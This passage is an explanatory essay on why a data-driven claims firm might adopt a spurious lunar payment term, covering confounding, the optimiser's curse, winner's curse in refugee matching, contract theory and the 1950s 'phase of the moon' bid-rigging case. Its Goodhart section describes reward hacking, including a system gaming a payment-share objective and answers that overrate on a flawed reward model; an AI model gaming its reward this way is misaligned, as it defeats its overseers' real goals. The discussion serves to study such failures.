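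Favouring patterns that hold under varied conditions can reduce the problem without intervening. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried this with systems that learn by copying expert demonstrations. Because such systems can pick up incidental features of the demonstrations, the researchers added a penalty for relying on features whose link to expert behaviour changed between settings. In one version of the method, a simulated four-legged robot's average score rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the experts' 4,304, though scores varied widely. They also report a consistent benefit in a simple navigation task, but in one configuration the system without the penalty did better than all four versions with it.

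This approach depends on variety in the data, and a lunar pattern could look stable throughout the firm's six months.

An agent that can act can also create the missing cases itself. Volodin and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent has to eat food to stay alive and collect keys to open chests. In two of the three worlds, the agent usually picked up a key before it ate, so its health tended to rise while it was holding the key. They fitted a linear model to predict each quantity from the values one step earlier, and the model wrongly linked keys to health.

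The model did this because its information about food was unreliable. That information sometimes showed food in empty cells, so food together with a key predicted health better than food alone. For the same reason, the moon carried more weight in the prediction when the firm had only a rough guess at each debtor's payday.

Random behaviour almost never led to the correct causal model in these two worlds, and neither did training the agent to score well in the game. Both mostly produced cases in which the agent had a key when it ate. The researchers therefore rewarded the agent for finding situations in which the model was wrong. One method tested a single link at a time:

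reward = value of the supposed cause − value of the supposed effect

To test the false link between keys and health, the agent earned the most reward by having many keys and poor health. Another method rewarded the agent for the model's total squared error, without choosing a link to test. Opening a chest used up the key, so the agent could then eat without one. Once the data included such cases, treating keys as a cause of health no longer helped the model.

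Volodin and colleagues define the best causal model *G* as the one with the smallest error under the worst possible behaviour π:

*G*\* = arg min over *G* of [max over π of *L*(*G*, π)]

Here *L* is the model's average squared error when the agent follows π. By this standard, a noisy measurement of the real cause can be better than a shortcut that predicts perfectly until someone changes their behaviour.

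The agent found the correct model more often through the interventions than through either form of ordinary behaviour. Rewarding total error worked best in the one world where the researchers fully compared their methods, because the other methods first had to pick the right link or quantity to test. But the worlds were tiny, the researchers had chosen their features by hand, and the agent could play thousands of games without affecting anyone. A claims firm has a few hundred settlements, and each experiment affects a real debtor.

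The failure of ordinary training is probably the more relevant result for the firm. If the firm always uses the term with the highest estimate, it will keep producing new-moon settlements and learn little about the alternatives. To separate the effect of payday from that of the moon, it needs some payments that fall just after payday but far from a new moon, and some that fall near a new moon but not just after payday. While paydays and new moons still coincide, it can get both kinds only from debtors whose wages arrive at other times of the month.

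## How optimisation selects the errors in a model

Suppose the claims firm had dealt with every confounder, and its model's remaining errors were random, too high as often as too low. The term with the highest estimate would still tend to do worse than estimated, because picking the highest estimate favours terms that the model has overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

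### The best of 200 worthless terms

Write μᵢ for the true value of term *i* and *V*ᵢ for the firm's estimate of it, and assume that each estimate is right on average. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for any particular term, so

E(max *V*) ≥ E(*V*ᵢ) = μᵢ, for every *i*

This includes the term that is truly best, so the highest estimate is, on average, at least as large as the highest true value. The term the optimiser picks can't be worth more than the highest true value, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which term it picks. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive the same result for systems that minimise a cost, where the chosen decision's estimated cost is on average too low.

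Smith and Winkler give the example of three options that are all worth zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

The claims firm has 200 terms to compare. Suppose it values each one by the extra money it would bring in over the next 100 debts of £2,000, compared with the firm's usual schedule. Each estimate has a standard error of £5,000, or 2.5% of the £200,000 at stake, and in truth none of the terms makes any difference. The highest of 200 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.746 standard deviations above the mean, so the best term will appear to be worth about

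2.746 × £5,000 ≈ £13,700

The lunar proposal's estimated gain was £120 on one debt of £2,000, or £12,000 over 100 debts. That is less than the highest estimate the firm should expect from 200 worthless terms. Like the largest chance correlation among 10,000 features, the highest estimate grows slowly with the size of the search. It would be about £7,700 for ten worthless terms and about £19,300 for 10,000.

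These figures assume independent errors. The firm's estimates all come from one model, so their errors are probably correlated, which reduces the effect. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 200 terms would appear to be worth about £9,700.

Real differences between the terms also reduce the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some miscalculated simulation figures in their paper, but the expected disappointment was still smaller when the true values were further apart. If one term really were worth £40,000 more than any other, it would almost always win, and its estimate would be about right on average.

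### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the firm knew beforehand about how much such terms usually matter. Suppose the true values of the terms follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and each estimate has a standard error of σ. The best estimate of a term's true value is then

τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²) × *V*

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the average. If true values vary by about £1,000, the multiplier is

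1,000² ÷ (1,000² + 5,000²) = 1/26

The apparent £13,700 falls to about £530, or £5.30 per debt. The term still has about a 30% chance of being worse than the usual schedule.

The result depends heavily on τ. If true values varied by £5,000, the same estimate would shrink only to £6,850. The firm could try to work out τ from the spread of its 200 estimates, which should have a standard deviation of £5,099 if τ is £1,000 and £5,000 if the terms are all equally good. But the standard deviation of 200 estimates is typically off by about £250 by chance, so the firm could not detect a difference of £99. It would have to rely on judgement or its experience with earlier changes to its terms.

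Shrinkage can also change which term ranks first. Suppose the firm has better evidence about a payday schedule, with an estimated value of £3,000 and a standard error of £1,000. With τ at £1,000, that estimate shrinks by half, to £1,500. The lunar estimate shrinks from £12,000 to about £460, so the payday schedule now ranks higher.

A second paper proposed a similar method in 2007, but *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of the people who wrote it, reports only three citations in 20 years. In *Post-Experiment Decisions*, He, Yang and Zhang (2026) extend the idea. They consider a retailer that tries self-checkout kiosks in a few shops, then has to decide whether to install them everywhere and how much stock each shop should hold. They start from the shrunk estimate and adjust it further if overestimating the effect would cost more or less than underestimating it. The claims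 firm might want a similar adjustment if a new payment schedule were expensive to reverse.

Other remedies build caution into the search. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) link the optimiser's curse to overfitting in machine learning and to what one finance researcher called the "error maximization effect" in choosing investments. They value each decision by its worst expected cost under any probability distribution close enough to the data. The allowance for error is larger when the recorded costs vary more, so a settlement term with erratic results would need a better average to be chosen.

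Iyengar and colleagues instead estimate the bias and subtract it. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, the uncorrected estimate made portfolios look better than they were. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the data for checking, made them look worse. The corrected estimate was close enough to the truth to identify the best setting.

### Why an accurate model can still promise false gains

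*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this effect, also commonly called the winner's curse, can survive even when the firm has unlimited data, so random error is only part of the problem.

To see how papers report the benefits of optimised decisions, the researchers first searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for studies that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and presented the improvement as a main result. GPT-5.2 screened 875 titles and abstracts and picked out 111 papers, which the researchers read and narrowed to 55. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, in which a model predicts the outcomes of decisions that nobody has tried. In 35 of the 53, the same fitted model both chose the decision and estimated its benefit. The claims firm also does this when it reports an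 expected recovery of £1,520.

The survey covers one journal and only papers with an improvement to report, so 96% may be too high for the field as a whole. Even so, few of the 53 papers made a correction. Three optimised against a range of possible models, and two used held-out data to adjust their estimates. In 25 papers, the researchers instead offered the model's accuracy as a defence, and in 19 they offered the stability of the results when they refitted the model to other samples.

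Bastani and colleagues group the defences into four: the model is accurate and stable, the historical decisions were random, the model is flexible enough to represent the truth, and separate data went into choosing the decision and evaluating it. They show that all four can hold while the reported gain is false. The bias is

average of (estimated outcome − true outcome), over the decisions that the system would make

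An accuracy test averages a model's errors over decisions people made in the past, so a model can score well on it and still predict poorly for the decisions the system prefers.

Their first example works like this when put in the firm's terms. Suppose a debtor can afford £99 a month. The firm recovers the whole instalment up to £99, but beyond that the recovery falls steeply and reaches zero at £100. The firm has set instalments at random between £0 and £100, and has unlimited records. It fits a straight line through zero and gets

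estimated recovery = 0.985 × instalment

This line explains about 96% of the variation in recovery. The optimiser picks an instalment of £100, with an estimated recovery of £98.50, but the firm recovers nothing. Evaluating the choice on separate data would not help, because a new sample would produce the same line.

A more flexible model could learn that recovery collapses after £99. But flexible models need regularisation, a penalty on large weights or complicated rules, to stop them fitting noise. This penalty can itself create a false gain, as the second example shows.

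Suppose the amount a debtor pays depends only on spare income, and each standard deviation above the average adds £100. Nearly all past debtors paid by instalments, and a few, chosen at random, paid a lump sum. The model has one weight for income and another that applies to income only among debtors who pay by instalments. Since almost everybody paid by instalments, the records provide little evidence for how to divide the £100 between the two weights. A penalty on squared weights is smallest when the split is equal, because 50² + 50² is half of 100².

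For a debtor whose income is one standard deviation below average, the model correctly predicts an instalment payment £100 below average. For a lump sum, it uses only the first weight and predicts £50 below average, which is £50 too high. The system therefore recommends lump sums for everyone with below-average income and reports a gain of about £20 per debtor across the whole caseload, when the true gain is zero.

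This model is accurate on past cases because lump sums are so rare in them. It is flexible enough to represent the truth, and the past decisions were random. With enough lump-sum cases, the false gain would disappear. Splitting the data wouldn't remove it, because a second model fitted to separate data would divide the £100 in the same way. Splitting only removes errors that differ from sample to sample.

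### The dispute over refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues then tested a system already in use. In 2018, a team led by Kirk Bansak proposed that governments use predictions to decide where to settle refugees. A model estimates each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, and an optimiser assigns people to maximise total predicted employment within the places available. In model-based studies, this team and another had estimated employment gains of between 22% and 75%.

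The critics built a simulated version in which matching could not help. They set each refugee's chance of employment to

½ × (effect of the refugee's characteristics) + ½ × (effect of the location)

If two refugees swap places, one gains exactly what the other loses, so no assignment can change the expected total as long as every place is full. The critics fitted models to 33,000 simulated refugees and then assigned another 1,000 to 43 locations, repeating the assignment 250 times. The 2018 team's method produced an estimated gain of about 60%.

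Two other types of model produced smaller false gains. The critics also evaluated the assignments with models fitted to resampled versions of the training data. This removed most of the bias for one of these two types, none for the other, and some for the 2018 method. They warn against treating any of the three as safe, because the ranking changed when they altered the simulation. They add that a false gain in a simulation does not prove that the gains reported on real data are false.

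A model-free evaluation avoids the bias by using only the refugees who happened to go where the system would have sent them. With 43 locations there are few such people, so the results vary widely. Bastani and colleagues think it is common to have enough data to fit a convincing model but not enough to check its recommendations. The claims firm is worse off because, if its 400 settlements were spread evenly over 200 terms, only about two debtors would have had the term that the system now recommends for them.

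The critics shared their argument with the 2018 team before publishing it, and the team responded with model-free estimates for the United States. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) reused the original data, in which 33.7% of refugees had found work, in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The model-based gain was 13.2 percentage points, and the simplest model-free estimate was 14.2. Across ten variations in data and method, the model-free gains ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. Estimates combining the two approaches were similar.

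The team concluded that the winner's curse had not produced the original results. They suggest that regularisation made their models underestimate the differences between locations. This is plausible and consistent with the lump-sum example, where regularisation produced a false difference, because the penalty can raise or lower an estimate depending on where the model places the weight that the penalty removes.

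Still, the evidence is weaker than the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 14.2 points runs from −0.4 to 28.8. Four of the ten model-free intervals include zero, and the ten variations share much of the same data. Three of the four intervals from the original data also include a gain half as large as the model-based one. The estimates make it likely that matching helps, but they are too imprecise to show how much the model overstates the gain, if it does.

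A randomised trial in Switzerland has since provided much better evidence. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) followed 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family. The Swiss migration authority randomly divided the cases into two groups between January 2020 and June 2023. Half received a canton recommended by the algorithm, and half received one drawn to imitate the usual procedure. Neither the officials nor the refugees knew which method had been used. The two groups had the same quota for each canton, so the algorithm could not succeed by sending more people to places with more jobs.

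Over three years, adults in the control group were employed for 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised employment by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), which was statistically significant, though the interval only narrowly excluded zero.

The gain was also smaller than the original forecast. The 2018 study had predicted that optimised placement in Switzerland would raise employment in the third year by 11 points, from 15% to 26%. The nearest equivalent in the trial was a gain of 4.6 points. An optimistic model may explain part of the shortfall, but the deployed system also had stricter quotas by nationality, had less data on each refugee and had to place people as they arrived. The pandemic also changed the job market.

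Predictions for the system that Switzerland actually used make a fairer comparison. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points and the trial found 3.9. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the measured effects were indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not planned this split in advance, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that the model's forecasts were reasonable under fairly normal conditions and too optimistic when the job market stopped resembling its training data.

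### Variables missing from the objective

A strange term can also come from what the objective leaves out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if a system optimises over many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

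Suppose the amount of money recovered is unrelated to the number of days between a due date and the nearest new moon. If the model gave that number a weight of exactly zero, all dates would tie, and the software would pick one by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first on the list. But a fitted weight is almost never exactly zero. If noise in the records produces a weight of −£1 per day, the optimiser chooses zero days, which is the new moon, and if it produces +£1 per day, the optimiser chooses the largest value available, which is the full moon.

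A linear model's estimate is always highest at one end of the range, so it would give a date at a recognisable phase of the moon rather than, for example, six days after the new moon. The resulting clause would look deliberate, even though noise had determined which phase it named. A model that can fit curves might give a date in between, which would be equally arbitrary but less noticeable.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether Russell's claim holds when variables need only take plausible values. The objection has some force here, because a single payment at a new moon falls on an ordinary calendar date. A year of such payments is more unusual, because twelve lunar months last about 354 days, so the due date moves about 11 days earlier in the calendar over the year. The firm's records contain only ordinary monthly schedules,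 so the model has no data on how debtors cope with that shift.

The firm's objective counts the money recovered, but not the staff time needed to manage moving dates or the inconvenience to debtors. The optimiser will therefore choose a term with a slightly higher estimate, however much of either it causes. The lunar term's estimated gain of £120 per debt shrinks to about £4.60, so if moving dates cost £6 per debt to administer, including that cost would rule the term out. The firm could also restrict the search to fixed calendar dates, which requires no estimate of the cost but excludes any unusual schedule that works.

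The AI agents described earlier, which searched the web during maths questions because of an irrelevant label, had a similar gap in their objective. It included no penalty for unnecessary searches until the researchers added one.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them as a means of control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and people now apply it to almost any measure that turns into a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four variants, and the claims firm could run into all of them:

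| Variant | What goes wrong | Example at the claims firm |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting the highest estimate also selects for error | The best of 200 worthless terms appears to be worth £13,700 |
| Extremal | A pattern fails at values that are rare in the records | The £100 instalment recovers nothing |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the outcome | New-moon due dates do not give debtors salaries |
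| Adversarial | People change their behaviour to exploit the measure | Debtors who learn that missed payments earn a discount start to miss them |

Shrinkage addresses only the regressional variant. If the model is wrong about £100 instalments, or confuses the effect of a salary with that of a due date, its errors do not average out to zero. Pulling every estimate towards the average by the same proportion then leaves the wrong term ranked first.

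Reward hacking is a different failure, although Goodhart's law often explains it. A system hacks its reward when it scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Suppose the firm had told its system to maximise the share of the agreed sum that debtors pay, instead of the money recovered. The system could then settle every £2,000 debt for £100. Nearly everyone would pay the £100, so the share would approach 100%, but the firm would lose most of its income.

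The firm can tell the two failures apart by trying each term and measuring the stated objective. After a few months, the lunar instalments would have recovered less money than the system estimated, while the £100 settlements would do as well as it predicted. More data or a better model could correct the lunar estimate but would only make the system more confident in the £100 settlements, so the firm has to change the objective to stop those settlements.

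The distinction between the optimiser's curse and reward hacking is less clear when the objective is itself a model. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which they fit to people's ratings of past answers to estimate how people would rate new ones. Training then favours answers with high estimates. An answer that the reward model overrates is an example of the optimiser's curse if the true objective is to satisfy people, but of reward hacking if the objective is the reward model's score.

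Over-optimising such a score can make the answers worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model judges 99% of answers perfectly, but always gives the top score to the other 1% because they contain some phrase it overvalues. Those answers are of average quality. A system writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It gets a good answer only if none of the *n* contains the phrase, so the average quality of the answer it keeps, in standard deviations above the mean, is

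0.99ⁿ × *m*ₙ

where *m*ₙ is the expected highest of *n* draws from a bell curve.

| Answers compared | Average quality of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.37 |

Quality peaks when the system compares between 20 and 25 answers and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. This decline depends on the type of error. If the reward model instead made independent, bell-shaped errors with the same spread as the true quality, half of any increase in the score would be a real improvement in quality, however many answers the system compared.

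A developer who asked people to rate a random sample of answers would find that the reward model was right 99% of the time. To discover the problem, the developer would need ratings of the answers the system keeps. When the system chooses each answer from 200 candidates, about 87% of the answers it keeps contain the phrase.

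## When a contract term makes no economic sense

Making a payment depend on something outside the contract makes economic sense only if the outside variable reveals something about a party's conduct, lets the parties share a risk, or helps them coordinate. Failing this test is a better reason to reject a lunar due date than how strange it looks.

How odd a term looks doesn't determine whether it passes this test. If a farmer's loan repayments fall when a particular rain gauge records a drought, the term passes, because drought cuts the farmer's income and the lender is sharing that risk. If a nurse's repayments follow a share index, the term looks more respectable but probably fails, because it just adds a risk that neither side had before.

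### Conduct, risk and coordination

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when a variable is useful for judging conduct. In his model, an agent chooses how much effort *a* to make, and a principal who cannot see that effort pays the agent. Both of them see a result *x*, which depends on effort and luck, and they may also see a signal *y*. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of result and signal splits into two factors:

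*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*; *a*)

Effort appears only in the second factor, which doesn't contain *y*, so anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal. If the probability doesn't split this way, both parties can do better by using the signal, however noisy, as long as it costs nothing to obtain and write into the contract.

Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it fails. For the same running time, he should receive more if the part that broke was outside his control than if it was in his care. News that a debtor's employer has closed would be similarly useful to the claims firm, because it helps to separate debtors who can't pay from debtors who won't.

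The proof also shows how to improve a contract that uses a worthless signal, and why, in Holmstrom's words, "pure randomization does not pay". Suppose the agent's pay depends partly on a coin toss. For each result of the agent's work, the principal can replace the two possible payments with a single certain payment that the agent likes just as much. The agent's incentive to work is unchanged, but the principal pays less on average, because an agent who dislikes risk will accept a little less in return for certainty.

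According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists believe the informativeness principle is the most robust result about contracts with hidden effort. But Holmstrom's proof assumes that the agent has one best level of effort, and he left open when that assumption holds. The result also doesn't show how much a signal is worth, so a weak signal may not be worth the cost of administering it.

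The principle for sharing risk comes from insurance. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, treated uncertainty as a commodity that insurers can trade at a price. He found that if each participant simply takes that price as given, the market will not generally reach a Pareto optimum, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. To reach one, the participants have to negotiate. Holmstrom draws on Borch's work for the condition that the best division of a risk must meet:

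value of an extra pound to one party ÷ value of an extra pound to the other = the same number in every outcome

When a bad harvest makes a farmer poorer, an extra pound becomes worth more to the farmer relative to the lender, and a smaller repayment restores the balance. A coin toss by itself doesn't change either party's wealth, so tying a payment to it can only upset that balance.

A variable can also be useful when the parties gain by coordinating their actions, even if it doesn't reveal conduct or share risk. For example, a due date just after payday costs the creditor almost nothing and falls when the debtor has money.

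### What a random term costs

Suppose two parties agree on a settlement of £100,000, then add a clause that raises it by 10% if a coin lands heads and lowers it by 10% if it lands tails. The average payment is still £100,000, but a party who dislikes risk is worse off.

Economists often describe that dislike with a constant, here 0.00001 per pound. For the payer, the clause is as bad as a certain extra payment *C*, where

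exp(0.00001 × *C*) = ½ × (exp(0.1) + exp(−0.1)) ≈ 1.0050

This gives a *C* of about £499. A common shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

½ × 0.00001 × 10,000² = £500

If the recipient dislikes risk as much as the payer does, the coin toss costs them about £1,000 in total. The cost grows with the square of the amount at stake, so a 20% swing would cost each of them almost £2,000. A 10% swing on one of the claims firm's £2,000 debts would cost the same payer only 20p. A debtor with no savings would probably mind much more. For someone a hundred times as averse to risk, the cost would be about £20.

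The same variation in a payment can be valuable if it offsets an existing risk. Suppose a debtor's income is equally likely to be £10,000 higher or £10,000 lower than expected, and both parties have the risk aversion above. Bearing the whole swing costs the debtor about £500. If the payment rises or falls by £5,000 along with the income, each party bears a £5,000 swing, at a cost of £125. The clause saves them £250 in total. If the £5,000 instead depended on a coin toss unrelated to either party's income, the clause would cost them £250 in total.

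### The moon as a calendar

Astronomers can calculate the moon's phases centuries ahead, unlike the result of a coin toss. When the firm and a debtor sign, they could replace "due at each new moon" with a list of dates without changing anyone's obligations. A lunar term adds no risk to the payments and can't insure against any, even if the amount changes with the phase, because both sides can work out every payment in advance.

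That leaves the cost of paying at a different time. If a lunar clause delays a £10,000 instalment by 15 days, and the interest rate is 8% a year, the creditor loses

£10,000 × 0.08 × 15/365 ≈ £33

Most of this is a transfer, because the debtor keeps the money for longer. If both sides can borrow and save at 8%, the debtor gains the £33 that the creditor loses. If the debtor would otherwise borrow at 30%, the delay saves the debtor £123, and together they are £90 better off. Bringing the payment forward by 15 days would reverse these gains and losses.

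The sums are smaller still for the claims firm. Suppose a debtor owes £2,000 in twelve equal instalments. If the first is due on the same day under either schedule, each later lunar date falls slightly further ahead, and the last instalment arrives ten days early. At 8%, the firm gains about £2.20 in interest over the whole agreement. The extra £120 that its system predicted would therefore have to come from debtors paying more of what they owe, not from the firm receiving the money sooner.

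A pointless lunar term may therefore do little harm and attract little attention. If the software printed the schedule as twelve dates, no single date would look odd to a manager, who might not notice that the dates followed the moon.

The harm grows with the consequences of missing a date. Suppose a debtor loses a £5,000 discount after a single late payment, and the lunar schedule raises the chance of that from 2% to 5%, as it might once new moons have drifted away from payday. The schedule then adds £150 to the debtor's expected loss, several times the interest on a £10,000 instalment. Interest also matters in a big commercial settlement, since 15 days' interest on £10 million is about £33,000.

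Loose drafting could also cause a dispute over dates. A new moon occurs at one moment for the whole world, and that moment can fall on Monday evening in London and Tuesday morning in Tokyo. A contract between companies in the two cities would have to specify a time zone or list the dates.

### Tides, festivals and lucky dates

A lunar term would make sense for some debtors. The largest tides, called spring tides, come shortly after each new and full moon. They uncover more of the shore, so somebody who gathers shellfish there may earn more at those times.

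Suppose a diligent gatherer collects 100 kg at a spring tide and 50 kg at a neap tide, while a careless one collects half as much each time. A haul of 50 kg could then come from the diligent gatherer at a neap tide or the careless one at a spring tide, and a buyer who knows the tide can tell which. The buyer should therefore set a higher bonus target at spring tides. The gatherer cannot influence the moon, but its phase helps the buyer judge effort, as the cause of the breakdown does in Holmstrom's example.

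If the gatherer owed money, instalments could fall due just after each spring tide. Spring tides come about every 14.8 days, so a clause that mentioned only new moons would miss half of them. A new-moon clause would better suit a crew that fished at night with lamps and caught less under a full moon. Neither clause would insure against storms, which are a risk because nobody can predict them months ahead.

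A model could still apply such a pattern to the wrong people. Suppose 5% of the firm's debtors work on fishing crews, and new-moon dates raise the share of their debt they pay by 10 percentage points. The average gain across all debtors is half a percentage point. A simple model might estimate that average correctly and recommend new-moon dates for everyone, although the dates would not increase what the other 95% pay.

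If a trader does well at the end of Ramadan, the payment term should name the festival rather than every new moon, because Ramadan follows the moon but comes once a year. The Islamic year has twelve lunar months, so Ramadan starts around 11 days earlier each year by the ordinary calendar. Suppose the trader agrees to pay £10,000 a year, ten days after Eid al-Fitr, the festival that ends Ramadan. A fixed calendar date would work equally well in the first year, but three years later it would fall about 33 days too late. That delay would cost the creditor £72 in interest and give the trader another month to spend the money.

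Lunar dates are known in advance, with the partial exception of Ramadan. In some countries, it begins only when observers see the new crescent, so the exact day can remain unknown until the evening before. A contract can avoid arguments by naming the authority whose announcement counts.

Lunar New Year is a weaker reason for a lunar clause. The traditional Chinese calendar adds a month every few years, which keeps the festival between about 21 January and 20 February. A shop that earns most of its money before the holiday could agree to pay on 1 March every year.

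A belief in lucky dates can also affect payment. If a debtor takes more care to pay on a date they consider lucky, choosing that date raises the amount recovered, even if the firm doesn't share the belief. The moon affects the payment only through the debtor's belief, so the same date would make no difference to a debtor who had never heard of the custom.

Beliefs cause more trouble when the parties disagree about the odds. Holmstrom notes that a signal with no information about effort has no use in sharing risk either, provided both sides hold the same beliefs. Suppose a debtor believes that share prices have a 60% chance of rising in the week after a new moon, while the firm believes the chance is 50%. They agree to cut the debt by £100 if prices rise and add £110 if they fall. By their own estimates, each expects to gain:

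debtor: 0.6 × £100 − 0.4 × £110 = £16

firm: 0.5 × £110 − 0.5 × £100 = £5

The clause adds a bet to the settlement. It creates no money, so the two sides can't both be right to expect a gain from it, and both now carry a risk they didn't have before. Both sides' willingness to sign a term is therefore not enough to show that it makes economic sense.

### The "phase of the moon" bidding scheme

The best-known commercial arrangement named after the moon was a criminal conspiracy to fix the prices that American manufacturers charged electricity companies. *Competition and Collusion in Electrical Equipment Markets* (Lean, Ogur and Rogers, 1982) reports that more than 30 manufacturers took part during the 1950s. Their meetings covered 20 product lines, with annual sales of almost $2 billion. The Justice Department began to investigate in 1959, after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power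 company, complained of identical sealed bids. The courts later fined the companies and jailed some of their executives.

For some contracts, the conspirators chose the winner in advance. While the companies' lawyers were arranging their pleas, Time magazine reported that executives used a "phase of the moon" or "light of the moon" formula to determine when each company should bid high and when it should bid low. The US Department of Justice calls this kind of scheme bid rotation, in which all the conspirators submit bids but take turns submitting the lowest.

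It is uncertain whether the formula followed the real moon. *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017), a newsletter article from the Ohio Attorney General, claims that the moon's phase on the bid date determined the winner, but gives no source. The earlier reports describe only turn-taking. At the time of the sentencing, Time again used the name "phase of the moon" and explained it as each firm "taking its turn in rotation at the low bid". The name could have been a joke about a cyclical rota.

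The firms' market shares also fit a rota slightly better than a rule based on the real moon, though they don't rule out the moon. *Electrical Equipment Purchasing Patterns of Utilities and Commercial Companies* (Tomic, 1985) reproduces the shares the firms allocated for sealed bids on switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. After 1958, General Electric had 39%, Westinghouse 35%, I-T-E 11%, Allis-Chalmers 8% and Federal Pacific 7%. To produce those shares, a lunar rule would have had to give General Electric about eleven and a half days of each lunar month and Federal Pacific about two. Even then, it would have worked only if contracts of similar value had arrived evenly through the month. With a rota, the firms could have given the next contract to whichever firm had fallen behind its share.

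Either version passes the test for coordination. The moon's phase would not have revealed the companies' costs or insured them against any risk, but each firm could have used a public calendar to see whose turn it was. The scheme made economic sense for the conspirators because it let them overcharge their customers. Anyone checking an unusual term should therefore also ask who outside the agreement might lose money because of it.

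A firm can use a calendar to see when its turn comes, but the calendar gives it no reason to wait. Suppose five firms take equal turns, and each contract brings the winner an extra $100,000 in profit. A firm that keeps to the scheme earns an average of $20,000 extra per contract. It could take nearly all of the $100,000 immediately by slightly undercutting the chosen winner. This temptation may help explain why the firms met so often. The Ohio Attorney General counts 25 meetings between November 1958 and October 1959, even though the firms supposedly only had to look up the phase of the moon to know whose turn it was.

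Historians of the case disagree about how well the agreements held. D. T. Armentano's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*, an article in Reason, argues that they failed almost completely. The economist quotes a General Electric manager who told a Senate subcommittee that the agreed figures were "only as good as the distance to the closest telephone". In late 1957 and early 1958, switchgear sold for up to 60% below catalogue prices. But the witnesses came from the companies involved, which customers could sue for damages, so they had a strong reason to deny that the meetings had raised prices.

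Other evidence suggests that the conspiracy had some effect. Lean and colleagues report that average annual returns on equity in the 1950s were at least 20% in five of the eight product markets they studied, compared with about 11% for all manufacturing. In the 1960s, after the meetings had stopped, only three of the markets reached 20%. They warn that many other things affect profits. Tomic compared large orders from electricity companies and industrial firms, and estimated that the electricity companies paid between 10% and 33% more in each year from 1957 to 1959. From 1961 to 1963, the prices the two groups paid differed by at most about 3%. Both groups bought from the conspirators, so the gap between them doesn't measure the total overcharge. But its near disappearance is hard to reconcile with Armentano's view that the meetings achieved nothing.

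If the winner did depend on the real moon, a customer with enough past bids could have found a lunar pattern that was not due to chance or a confounder. The customer could then have predicted the winner from the date, and even changed the winner by moving the date. It would still have paid the inflated price, because the firms had agreed on both the low bid and whose turn it was to make it.

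## How to test whether a proposed term rests on a real effect

An economic argument can explain how a payment term might work, but the claims firm still has to find out whether new-moon dates would make its debtors pay more. It can run several checks on past settlements, then a trial on new ones. The easier checks mainly test whether the pattern arose by chance. Confounders are harder to rule out, especially if the firm never recorded them.

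### Settlements from a later period

The simplest check is to write down the lunar term, wait, and look at settlements that arrive afterwards. These are a better test than held-out cases from the original six months, because new moons fell close to payday in that period and the two have since drifted apart.

If the original pattern was a fluke, its expected strength in the later records is zero. If it came from payday, it should weaken and then reverse. The formula given earlier multiplies its strength by cos(2π*u*/990), where *u* is the number of days between the coincidence of the two cycles and the middle of the records:

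next six months: cos(2π × 180/990) ≈ 0.42

six months after that: cos(2π × 360/990) ≈ −0.65

Suppose the lunar column had a correlation of 0.22 with payment in the original records, all of it due to payday. The firm should expect a correlation of about 0.09 in the next half-year and −0.14 in the one after. With 400 settlements in each half-year, the standard error is 0.05, so a result of 0.09 would be hard to interpret. It could be chance, a fading payday effect or a real lunar effect that the first search had exaggerated. A result of −0.14 would be clearer, because a real benefit from new moons should not turn into a disadvantage. The firm therefore needs at least another year of records.

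Testing a term on later cases won't expose a confounder that persists. If one client keeps sending salaried debtors whose agreements start at a new moon, the pattern will look just as strong next year.

The firm's later records can also become a less reliable check as it tests more terms on them. If it tests 20 independent, worthless terms at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

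### Placebo cycles and placebo outcomes

A placebo variable resembles the one under test but has no plausible effect on payment. For the moon, the obvious placebos are cycles of other lengths, such as 23 or 37 days. If these predict payment as well as the lunar cycle does, there is no reason to single out the moon.

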